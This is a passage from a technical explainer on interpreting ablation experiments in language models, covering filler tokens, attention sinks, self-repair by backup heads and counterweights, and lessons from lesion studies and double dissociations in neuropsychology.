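For FLUX, the researchers replaced activations before every attention block at every step and measured how similar the resulting image was to the normal one. Similarity was 0.91 with only the words intact, 0.72 with only the padding intact, and 0.46 with neither. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cosy living room, the padding alone gave a cosy image that didn't match the prompt well. Images made from the words alone matched the prompts as well as the normal images did, though they often lacked some visual details.

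*Padding Tone* compares FLUX's padding to "registers", places where a model can write information and read it back later. This supports the idea that a model can use meaningless positions as memory. It doesn't show that the padding adds computation, since the model might have kept the same visual details elsewhere without it. FLUX also returns to the padding over many diffusion steps, which a language model can't do with a dot in a single pass.

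### Attention sinks hold little or nothing

Punctuation can also matter without storing anything useful. *Padding Tone* notes that earlier studies found attention heads often focus on full stops, special separator tokens or the first token of a text, and interpreted this as a way for a head to do nothing. These positions are attention sinks, like the first four tokens in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. Chauhan and colleagues cite work by Barbero and colleagues suggesting that sinks help in long texts by keeping the activations at different tokens from becoming too alike.

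Overwriting a sink can do serious damage even though no information about the question is lost. If the replacement's key attracts less attention, heads that would normally do nothing must put their weight elsewhere and copy irrelevant material. If the replacement has a larger value vector, those heads copy that vector into their output.

Because attention weights alone can't distinguish a sink from a store, Tigges and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector at that position. Suppose a head puts 60% of its weight on a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and 20% on a comma whose value vector has length 2. The token contributes only 0.06, compared with 0.4 from the comma. By this measure, the relevant heads still drew heavily on the commas in the party stories.

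A long value vector might still be the same for every text, which a swap can test. If the full stop is only a sink, a full stop from another text should work just as well. The swaps in GPT-2 and DeepSeek moved answers towards the other text, so those full stops carried content. They may also have worked as sinks, in which case zeroing them would have done harm both by removing content and by disrupting the sink.

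### The same problem in brain research

Neuroscientists met these difficulties long before anyone ablated a language model. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the British psychologist Richard Gregory describes a radio that howls after somebody removes a part. The howling doesn't show that the part was a howl suppressor, because removing it leaves a different system in which every remaining part works under changed conditions. Gregory had made this argument in his first paper, when researchers still called early AI research cybernetics.

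GPT-2 fails when the full stops are zeroed at layer 4 and the words are left intact, but it succeeds when most of the words are zeroed too. The failure therefore shows how the remaining parts behave together after the damage, and little about what the full stops do.

A lesion can also cut *fibres of passage*, connections that merely run through the damaged area. Researchers had long thought that the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, helps monkeys adjust when a choice stops bringing a reward. The evidence included lesions made by aspiration, which sucks out the tissue. But as *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function* explains, macaques have no trouble with this task if the experimenter instead injects a toxin that spares the passing fibres. *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage* (Eldridge, Mohanty and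 colleagues, 2024) identified one set of connections that aspiration cuts, which lead to the anterior cingulate cortex.

Overwriting everything at a dot resembles aspiration, because it removes both what the model computed there and what it copied there for later use. The nearest equivalent of the toxin might be to ablate only the MLP layers at the dots and leave attention intact, so that information can still move in and out. If accuracy stayed high, that would suggest the dots mainly pass information along rather than compute with it. This method separates the two roles imperfectly, because attention transforms what it copies, and later layers may depend on MLP outputs for reasons unrelated to the task.

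Damage can also impair a region that it doesn't touch. *Characterization of structural and functional network organization after focal prefrontal lesions* (Noonan, Geddes and colleagues, 2022) defines *diaschisis* as a loss of activity in neurons that have suddenly lost their input from a damaged area. It describes a computer model of the brain by Alstott and colleagues in which deleting 5% of the regions significantly changed how activity in the others was related, but the network stayed fairly well connected physically until more than 15% were deleted.

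Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues (2025), in *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage*, studied a man known as SM, who has great difficulty recognising objects. He named 61% of pictured objects correctly, while people without brain damage named 97%. Scans showed a lesion of about one cubic centimetre on the right side of his brain, although doctors might have expected such a severe problem to come from damage on both sides. The matching area on the left was intact but responded abnormally. In earlier scans, the abnormal responses appeared when he had to tell objects apart but not when he simply looked at them. A researcher who attributed the whole deficit to the damaged tissue would overestimate what that tissue does.

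### Sudden silence and permanent loss

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, tested whether suddenly inactivating a brain region makes the region seem more important than it is. They trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, which rats can still do after losing their motor cortex. But when the researchers injected a drug that silences neurons into a small part of the motor cortex, performance collapsed. One rat that received both the drug and a permanent lesion did badly under the drug but showed no impairment ten days after the lesion.

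They found the same contrast in zebra finches. A brain area called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which controls the timing of the song. Birds with Nif destroyed sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Birds with Nif suddenly silenced by a drug sang within about twenty minutes, but their songs were as disordered as those of young birds just starting to learn. Injecting the same dose closer to HVC had no effect, so the disorder was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

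To see what happened in those two missing days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped at once, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. By the second day the song was back to normal, and over a few days HVC's activity returned to its earlier pattern. The birds recovered too quickly, and sang too little in that time, for relearning to be likely. In a simulation, neurons that adjusted their own sensitivity after losing input could produce a similar recovery.

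Otchy and colleagues call a region *permissive* if a behaviour depends on its activity in the moment but the region supplies no essential information or computation. An *instructive* region supplies information or computation that the rest of the system can't get elsewhere. An attention sink is permissive, and a dot that does added computation is instructive. Storage fits neither category neatly, because the model uses the information at the dot but could have read it from the question.

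### Where the comparison holds for a single forward pass

An ablation in a language model resembles the drug more than the permanent lesion. The weights stay fixed, so later layers must process unusual activations without learning to handle them. A large fall in accuracy can therefore exaggerate the role of the ablated position, just as silencing Nif exaggerated its role in song. Later layers can partly compensate within the same pass, but only in ways they have already learned.

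The rats and finches recovered because their brains changed over hours or days. A model doesn't change like this during a single pass, so repeating the test the next day gives the same result. Retraining the model with the ablation in place would let it adapt, but it might learn a new method, from which we could infer little about the old one.

Deleting the dots from the prompt is a more useful counterpart to the permanent lesion. The model then processes an ordinary prompt with no damaged activations. If overwriting the dots lowers accuracy but deleting them doesn't, the result has the same pattern as Otchy and colleagues' findings and matches the rows for storage and displaced computation in the table of explanations. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that an animal may recover either because the lost area was never directly involved or because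 another area took over. When the dots are deleted, the model can't learn to compensate because its weights don't change, but it may still do the displaced computation at another position.

The spread of damage is also easier to trace in a transformer than in a brain. Brain areas send signals back and forth, so a lesion on the right can affect the left, which can affect the right again. In an ordinary decoder-only transformer, damage at a dot spreads only to later layers and positions, so the question's activations do not change.

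Experimenters can also hold parts of the model at their normal values, as Tigges and colleagues did with attention. Suppose overwriting the dots lowers accuracy from 70% to 30%, but only to 60% when the attention weights are held at their values from the intact run. Most of the damage then came from later heads attending to the wrong places, which is closer to diaschisis than to the loss of a computation. If accuracy still falls to 30% with the attention weights held fixed, the contents of the dots matter more, although the model may still have copied them from the question.

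## When ablation does nothing: backups, counterweights and recovery

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. If an experimenter overwrites the dots in the tungsten question and the model still answers 80, the dots may have contributed nothing to the original answer. Or the model may normally compute the sum at the dots and also compute it at the answer position, either every time or only when the dots no longer supply it.

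A model's answer can stay the same after an active component, A, is removed, for at least three reasons. Another component, B, may do the same work in every run, or it may be a backup that does the work only when A fails. B may also normally oppose A, so that removing A also removes the opposition. The table gives an invented example of each, using the margin, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the strongest wrong one. The model answers correctly when the margin is positive. In the last row, the rest of the model contributes 2 to the margin.

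| Role of B | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed | A removed, B held at its normal output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alongside A | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Backup for A | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposes A | 10 − 7 + 2 = 5 | 2 | 12 | 2 | −5 |

Removing A leaves the answer correct in every row. Removing B alone identifies the opponent, because the margin rises from 5 to 12. A backup is harder to tell from a component that works alongside A, especially if the experimenter records only accuracy. To distinguish them, the experimenter records B's output in a normal run, then removes A while holding B at that output (last column). The answer stays correct if B was already contributing to it, but if B was a backup, it can't take over and the margin falls to zero.

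Backups and opponents both produce self-repair, because B's contribution changes after the damage. Only components downstream of A can respond like this.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Three attention heads, called name movers, attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. In a separate test, the five tokens that a name mover scored highest included the name it attended to more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

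The researchers then knocked out all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any similar heads. The margin between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. Other heads were now supplying the name, and the researchers called the eight most influential backup name movers. Before the knockout, four of these had behaved much like name movers. Two had copied both names equally, one had favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

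The researchers also found two heads that *lower* the score of the name they attend to, and called them negative name movers. The same small circuit therefore contains both backup heads and heads that counteract the name movers. They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

### The Hydra effect

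In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

*The Hydra Effect* compared two measures of a layer's importance. Its *direct effect* is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred token, with everything else held fixed. Its *total effect* is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and later layers are allowed to respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers also lose an input they may need, which should make the total effect at least as large.

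This was partly because later attention layers contributed more after the damage. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, layer 20 made up some of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its severed heads. The other reason was that late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The mix changed with depth, and after damage to layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

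A small ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a layer is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues even suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation.

### Partial and noisy repair

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) ablated individual heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. It measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

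When many of the later-layer heads in several model families were ablated, the rest of the model partly compensated on average. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, ranging from almost none to more than the head had contributed, in which case the ablation improved the prediction.

Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from another head or neuron. Before a transformer turns the final residual stream into scores, it divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. Suppose the right token has a score of 15, of which one head contributes 0.5. Removing that head should lower the score to 14.5. But if the ablation also makes the divisor 2% smaller, every remaining contribution grows by about 2%, and the score falls only to about 14.8. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average,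 though they treat this as a rough figure. Zero ablation can inflate it, because zeroing a head may shorten the vector considerably. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its normal value.

Some of the MLPs' response can be traced to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last MLP layer often compensated for a tenth or more of the direct effect lost when one head was ablated. Many of these neurons had been counteracting the head, and this counteracting effect weakened after the ablation. The neurons that compensated varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens, so an experimenter can't identify the repairing neurons once and then control for them everywhere.

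Models aren't ablated in normal use, so it is odd that they have backups. One possible explanation is that several heads can do the same job, and each responds to a signal in the residual stream that remains until the job is done. The earliest head does the job and cancels the signal. If that head is ablated, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. In support of this, Rushing and Nanda found that GPT-2's backup name movers also move names in ordinary text, and that they begin to do so in the Mary and John sentences when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. On this view, the backups are ordinary heads that are inactive in these sentences because earlier heads have already done the job. The explanation is incomplete, since some basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have backups.

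### Searching for backups after the damage

The usual way to find important components is to ablate them one at a time in an otherwise intact model. This can't distinguish a silent backup from an irrelevant component, because removing either changes nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, instead measure each component twice:

score of B = (effect of removing B after A is gone) − (effect of removing B while A is present)

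In the invented example, the score is 5 − 0 = 5 for the backup and 5 − 5 = 0 for the parallel component, which works alongside A. The opponent scores 0 − 7 = −7, because removing it changes the margin by 7 while A is present but has no effect once A is removed. The method needs a graded measure of the output, because counting only right and wrong answers would give the backup and the parallel component the same score. Gong and colleagues measure changes in the scores of all possible next tokens, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

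Gong and colleagues tested conditional co-ablation on GPT-2 small by removing the three name movers and ranking the other 141 heads. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 by chance. Ordinary single ablation scored 0.60 and conditional co-ablation 0.94. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed scored 0.76, so it matters to compare each head's effect before and after their removal. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC dropped to about 0.40, which shows that the method was not just detecting heads that respond to any disturbance. The top of the ranking still included heads that nobody had identified as backups.

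They also checked that the backups cause the repair. Removing the name movers raised the backups' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers held the backups at their normal outputs, as in the last column of the table, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Normalisation doesn't explain these results, because fixing the divisor raised the AUC to 0.98.

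The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. The scores correlated positively with an independent measure of repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the experimenter to know which components to remove first.

### Counterweights and the affine law

*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that one of GPT-2's negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10, lowers the score of words that the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. It does this for words in general, not only names. If the name movers no longer promote "Mary", this head suppresses "Mary" less. This effect explained 39% of self-repair in one setting.

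Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this. On their dose scale, described earlier, +1 leaves a component unchanged, 0 removes its true-or-false signal and −1 gives it the signal of the opposite statement. In each of four models they identified one or two "core" neurons that together carried a little over half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They then set the core to different doses and measured how much other units contributed to the right verdict. For a unit r, they fitted

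E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the core's dose, and E(λ) is how much the margin for the right verdict falls when we set r to the value it would have on the opposite statement. A positive E means that r supports the right verdict. The constant "own" is r's contribution when the core carries no signal, and γ is the change in that contribution per unit of dose. If γ is negative, r is a *counterweight*, whose contribution rises as the core's signal falls. If γ is positive, r is a *relay*, which passes the signal on.

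For one neuron in Gemma 2 on true statements, own is −0.33 and γ is −0.73. In the intact model the neuron contributes −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06, so it opposes the right verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes −0.33, and at −1 it contributes +0.40. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, the contribution is the same linear function of dose throughout, but someone who compared only the first and last values might conclude that the neuron had reversed its effect to compensate for the intervention.

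Of the 81 units the researchers tested downstream of the core, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. A nonzero slope shows that a unit responds to the core, but not that its response is linear. To test for linearity, they fitted the lines to responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model.

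These results are evidence against a unit doing nothing until the signal falls below some threshold and then switching on. They don't show that the response is linear, because the new doses lie between the old ones, where any smooth curve would predict the responses fairly well. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the straight line's squared error. Each measurement is also an average over hundreds of prompts, so the response could look gradual even if a unit switched on abruptly at a different dose on each prompt. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the line no longer fits.

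The ratio of counterweights to relays is also weak evidence about models in general, because the four models gave true-or-false verdicts at a single answer position and the researchers chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". They repeated the test on ten heads in GPT-2's name-moving circuit, where seven followed the law, all of them counterweights. The copy-suppression head had a slope of −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The ten heads included seven backup heads, two of which showed no clear response.

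*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that opposition is common in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to write a vector that partly reversed what the previous layer had written. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Numbers and punctuation, which experimenters often use as filler, were among the tokens with the most corrections. But the pattern was absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain that model's backup heads.

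### Separating the sources of repair

If self-repair has several sources, a single figure for it hides which one is at work. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split it up with the identity

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose, and H is the harm that remains in the final margin. R is the part that copy-suppression heads give back by suppressing less, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. They damaged the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models, aiming for a similar loss in each. These are the results for three of them:

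| Model | Lost contribution (D) | Released suppression (R) | Other components (B) | Normalisation (N) | Remaining harm (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The two smaller models recovered fully, with slightly better margins than before the ablation. The recovery came mostly from released suppression in the smallest model and from other components in the 1B model. The 12B model recovered only about a third of the loss. An ablation that does nothing in a small model may therefore reduce the margin in a larger one, even if the ablated heads play the same role in both.

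The 12B model still had working backups. When Gupta and colleagues held selected heads at their normal outputs, the harm from ablation rose from 0.58 to 0.88. The net figure for other components was small, perhaps because helpful and harmful changes partly cancelled, but the researchers have not tested this.

They found a similar trend for compression, which developers use to make models cheaper to run. When they rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4-bit numbers, 55% of the loss in the heads' contribution showed up in the output of the smallest Pythia model and 91% in the largest, though the share did not rise steadily with size. A compressed model can thus keep its benchmark score even though the heads it relies on have deteriorated. All of these experiments used sentences like the one about Mary and John.

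### Whether the accounts conflict

Ahmad and colleagues describe self-repair as the release of opposition already present in the intact model, while Gong and colleagues describe backups that take over. The measurements conflict less than these descriptions suggest, because a unit can have a negative slope without opposing the answer in the intact model. Suppose own is 1.7 and γ is −1.1. The unit contributes 0.6 in the intact model and 1.7 once the core's signal is gone, much like the backup heads that Gong and colleagues measured. Ahmad and colleagues would call it a counterweight, although it supports the right answer in both states.

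The affine law describes the shape of the response. It rules out a sudden switch, but backups could still take over the function of the ablated component. Gong and colleagues' results also fit a gradual response, since the backups contributed more with each name mover removed.

Researchers disagree more about what the backups respond to. Ahmad and colleagues treat γ as a fixed coupling between the core and the later unit, and they found that its size correlates with how closely the later unit's input weights match the core's output. Gupta and colleagues tested the direct connection by hiding the retrieval heads' output from selected later heads while leaving it visible to the rest of the model. Copy-suppression heads reacted to this, but backup heads hardly changed. The backups in Pythia therefore seem to respond to wider changes in the computation. The slope γ can't distinguish a direct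 response from an indirect one, because a change in the core may reach a later unit through components in between.

Estimates of normalisation's share also differ. Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5% of the responses they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. This may be because Ahmad's group gave the core the opposite signal instead of removing its output, and giving the opposite signal doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm.

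### Recovery in brains and in frozen networks

Biologists call it *degeneracy* when different structures can produce the same result, and redundancy when the structures are copies of one another. GPT-2's backups include both kinds, since only half of them resembled name movers before the ablation. A degenerate backup is easy to miss because it is hard to tell from its normal behaviour what it can replace.

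Brains can also recover by changing, as those of the rats and finches did, so a patient's later performance may depend on circuits that formed or changed after the damage. A language model with frozen weights can't relearn, so its self-repair is evidence of an ability it had before the damage. This is much harder to establish in a recovered patient.

A second injury sometimes improves a function that the first one impaired. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference*, describe cats whose visual attention suffered after damage to the cortex and recovered after further damage to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. They also cite a patient who stopped noticing things on the left after damage to the right parietal lobe. A later lesion to the frontal eye field on the left side of the brain reversed the problem.

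The two main explanations are that the second lesion removes a region that was inhibiting the function, or that it triggers a period of heightened learning. Sajid and colleagues simulated the learning explanation with a model that hears words and repeats them. The model was right 95% of the time when intact and 62% after a first lesion. When they added a mild second lesion after 20 trials, accuracy rose to 84.5% by trial 100, because the model learned more from each new word. A severe second lesion reduced accuracy to 34%. The simulation shows that learning could produce such an effect, but it doesn't show that learning did so in the cats or the patient.

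Only the inhibition explanation can apply to a frozen network. Suppose component A adds 5 to the margin, component B always subtracts 3, and the rest of the model adds 2, so the intact margin is 4. Removing A lowers it to −1, and the answer is wrong. Removing B as well raises it to 2, and the answer is right again, without any learning. Somebody who ablated only A would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't answer without it.

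### Joint ablations and Shapley values

Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) argue in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* that researchers strictly need to test every combination of intact and damaged regions, partly because of paradoxical lesions. For two components, this takes four runs. In the table at the start of this section, removing either A or its backup alone does nothing, and only removing both shows that the model needs one of them.

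A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, turns such results into a share of credit for each component. Start with a model in which all n components are ablated, and restore them one at a time. Each component's credit is the improvement when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of components restored before component i, and v(S) is the performance with only S intact. When B is a backup for A, whichever is restored first adds 5 and the other adds nothing, so each has a share of 2.5. When B works alongside A, each has a share of 5. When B opposes A, A adds 10 if restored first and 3 if restored second, so its share is 6.5. B adds 0 if restored first and −7 if restored second, so its share is −3.5. In each case, the shares add up to the difference between the intact margin and the margin with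 both removed.

These shares describe what components can do across all states of damage, which may differ from what they did in the normal run. The backup receives as much credit as A even though it contributed nothing while A was intact. To find out which component contributed in the normal run, the experimenter still needs to measure their outputs or hold one of them fixed.

There can also be too many combinations to test. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each half of the brain into eight regions, which gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations per side, but they had data from only 148 stroke patients, so they trained a statistical model to predict the missing results. An experimenter with a language model can run all 256. But a hundred dots have about 10³⁰ combinations, so the experimenter would have to sample random orders or treat blocks of dots as single components.

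Ablating dots one at a time can mislead, as in the earlier example of two dots that both held 80. None of the self-repair experiments above ablated filler positions, so they don't show how often dots back each other up. The simplest precaution is to overwrite the whole row of dots in every layer.

If accuracy still doesn't change, and the replacement removed the dots' content, any accuracy gain from the dots must be a generic effect, as in the earlier table of explanations. The dots may still have stored information or done displaced computation that the answer position could also do. Likewise, the Coconut models' latent thoughts may have held part of the solution even though removing them changed almost nothing.

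## What dissociations between positions can prove

Overwriting a whole row of dots tests whether the model depends on the row, but not whether different dots have different functions. To investigate that, an experimenter can overwrite one group of dots at a time and compare the effects on two tasks. Neuropsychologists have compared the effects of brain damage this way since the 1950s and have long disagreed about how much such comparisons prove.

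### Single and double dissociation

In a *single dissociation*, damage impairs one task and spares another. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) discusses an example from a 1955 paper by the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. Damage to the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If patients can still tell them apart by touch as well as before, the temporal lobes may be specialised for vision, but Teuber pointed out that the visual task might simply be more vulnerable to damage there. In another example, given by Tim Shallice in 1988, a patient can read common words but not rare ones. We wouldn't conclude that the brain has a separate system for rare words, because rare words are just harder.

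Teuber thought a *double dissociation* would be better evidence. This requires a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who shows the reverse pattern. The table gives invented scores for five patients.

| Pattern | Patient | Touch | Sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single dissociation | A | 90% | 40% |
| Double dissociation without a crossover | B | 90% | 60% |
| | C | 20% | 40% |
| Double dissociation with a crossover | D | 90% | 40% |
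| | E | 40% | 90% |

Patient A may have damage to a single system that both tasks use, if the sight task relies on it more. Damage to a single system could also explain the scores of B and C. Suppose scores on the touch task stay high under mild damage and then collapse, while scores on the sight task decline steadily. A patient with mild damage (B) will then do better on touch, and a patient with severe damage (C) will do better on sight. Shallice calls such patterns *resource artefacts*.

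If more damage never improves a score, different amounts of damage to a single system can't explain the scores of patients D and E. D does better than E on touch, so D would need to have less damage. But E does better than D on sight, so E would need to have less damage, which is a contradiction. The argument therefore depends on comparing two patients on the same task, rather than two tasks in the same patient.

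Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test in 1988, which works even if more of a resource helps one task and harms the other. In the argument set out in *Beyond Existence* (Kadlec and van Rooij, 2003), p is the efficiency of a single mental process, and the scores on the two tasks are t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p). If each function only rises or only falls as p increases, the two scores must either always move together or always move in opposite directions. In a *reversed association*, they move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another, so a single process of this kind can't explain the results. Adding a patient who scores 30% on both tasks would turn the results for D and E into a reversed association, because D does better than this patient on both.

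A reversed association doesn't show that the two processes are independent. In an example from Kadlec and van Rooij, t₁ = p₁ + p₂ and p₂ = −p₁², so p₁ determines p₂. Then t₁ = p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If t₂ = p₁, raising p₁ from 0.2 to 0.4 improves both scores, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 improves t₂ and lowers t₁. Dots can also depend on each other, because the model can read earlier dots when it computes the activations at later ones.

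Double dissociations have helped refute specific theories. In the 1960s, the dominant theory held that information enters long-term memory through short-term memory. This could explain HM, a patient who could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories after brain surgery. A few years later, Warrington and Shallice studied KF, a patient the theory could not explain. When KF heard two digits, he could recall only the first, yet he learned new material normally. Information must have reached his long-term memory by some other route.

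The same reasoning works for dots. Suppose the experimenter thinks information about carbon reaches the answer position through dots 11–15 and then dots 31–35. If overwriting dots 11–15 in every layer doesn't affect the model's answers to questions about carbon, the information must have another route to the answer position.

### What the inference assumes

Neuropsychologists who infer separate components from a double dissociation have to assume that damage removes a part and leaves the rest working as before. Alfonso Caramazza called this *transparency* in 1986. Max Coltheart calls it *subtractivity*, meaning that damage can impair or delete components but can't add new ones. Neuropsychologists also assume that all healthy people have the same components, because the two kinds of damage usually occur in different people.

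Language models satisfy part of this better than brains do. The experimenter can damage the same model in both ways, starting from identical weights each time, and overwriting activations doesn't create new components. But the undamaged components may work differently afterward. Martha Farah used the term *locality* assumption for the idea that damage affects only the component it hits. In 1994, she argued that this assumption is probably wrong in general, because the parts of the brain interact.

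Later evidence from patients also suggests that many functions aren't located in a single brain region. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* (Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues, 2023) reports that amnesia can follow damage outside the hippocampus, the region researchers most associate with memory. The lesions that cause it are in various places but fall within one connected network.

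In 2000, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell questioned both single and double dissociations. Zavaglia and colleagues, who discuss their work, add that some people with brain damage or sensory loss do better than healthy people on certain tasks. More damage can improve a score in such cases, so the argument about patients D and E no longer holds. Zavaglia and colleagues think that adding a third region and a third task wouldn't solve the problem, because the regions would still interact.

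*How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) uses an everyday example to show that compensation alone can produce a double dissociation. A right-handed person normally uses their legs and right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If they injure the hand, they can pick fruit with the other one but can't write properly. If they injure their legs, they can write while sitting on a chair but can hardly pick any fruit. A model could likewise use two groups of dots for both tasks, and the tasks could differ only in how well the model compensates for losing each group.

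### Double dissociations without separate modules

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a double dissociation in a single artificial neural network that had learned to read 40 words. Direct connections turned the letters into a rough version of the word's meaning, and a set of "clean-up" connections refined it. When Plaut removed 20% of the connections from the letters to the next layer, the network became much worse at reading abstract words than concrete ones. Removing 70% of the connections to the clean-up units harmed its reading of concrete words more.

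Real patients show both patterns. One could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while another could read 13% and 67%. In Plaut's network, all the connections help to process both types of word, whereas the traditional inference from these patients would be that the brain has a separate module for each type. Concrete words have more features of meaning, so they use the network's clean-up connections more, while abstract words depend more on the direct ones.

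Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, thinks this dispute is mostly about the word "module". The double dissociation correctly shows that the two sets of connections contribute to the two types of word to different degrees, but it would be a mistake to conclude that either set is *for* one type of word.

Random damage can also produce double dissociations. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) argue that double dissociations may just be the two tails of a bell curve, because among many damaged copies of a network, a few will happen to do unusually badly on one task and a few on the other. Davies reports a larger study by Plunkett and Bandelow, who trained one network to form plurals and past tenses and then damaged it 13,720 times, each time removing a random 1% of its connections. In 126 cases, the network kept at least 95% of its original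 performance on regular verbs but at most 50% on irregular ones, and in one case the pattern was reversed.

Such accidents are more common in small networks. Bullinaria found that in a network with 30 hidden units, a single unit's contribution to an output was often larger than the sum of all the contributions, because many of them cancelled out. Removing one unit could therefore change the answer unpredictably. With 100 units, this rarely happened. In large enough networks, the double dissociations disappeared and only a single dissociation remained, in which regular items survived more damage than irregular ones. Ablating positions may cause the same problem even in a large language model, because a row of ten dots has only ten positions, and one dot could make a large difference to the answer.

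A double dissociation can mislead even if it isn't due to chance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscientists' methods on a simulated microprocessor, a system that engineers understand completely. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still run each of three video games, one of which was Donkey Kong. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. But transistors perform small, general operations, such as part of an addition, and these transistors performed operations that one game happened to need and the other two didn't. Calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore misinterpret the result. Repeating the experiment more carefully wouldn't fix this mistake, because the measurements are already correct.

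Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001) object to how researchers choose their patients. To find a double dissociation, researchers look for "pure" cases, in which only one ability is impaired, but they need a theory of the modules to decide which cases are pure. If a patient doesn't fit the theory, researchers can exclude the patient or add another module, so the theory is hard to refute.

### Evidence rather than proof

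Davies argues that neuropsychologists don't generally treat a double dissociation as proof of separate modules, although Teuber wrote that one was needed for "conclusive proof". Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion doesn't follow logically. Coltheart, one of the best-known defenders of the method, describes it as inference to the best explanation. On this view, Plaut's network shows that separate modules aren't the only explanation of a double dissociation, but they may still be the best one in a given case.

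Davies uses Bayes' theorem to make this more precise. Let D be a double dissociation, and compare the theory that the two tasks use separate systems with the theory that they use a single one:

P(separate | D) / P(single | D) = [P(D | separate) / P(D | single)] × [P(separate) / P(single)]

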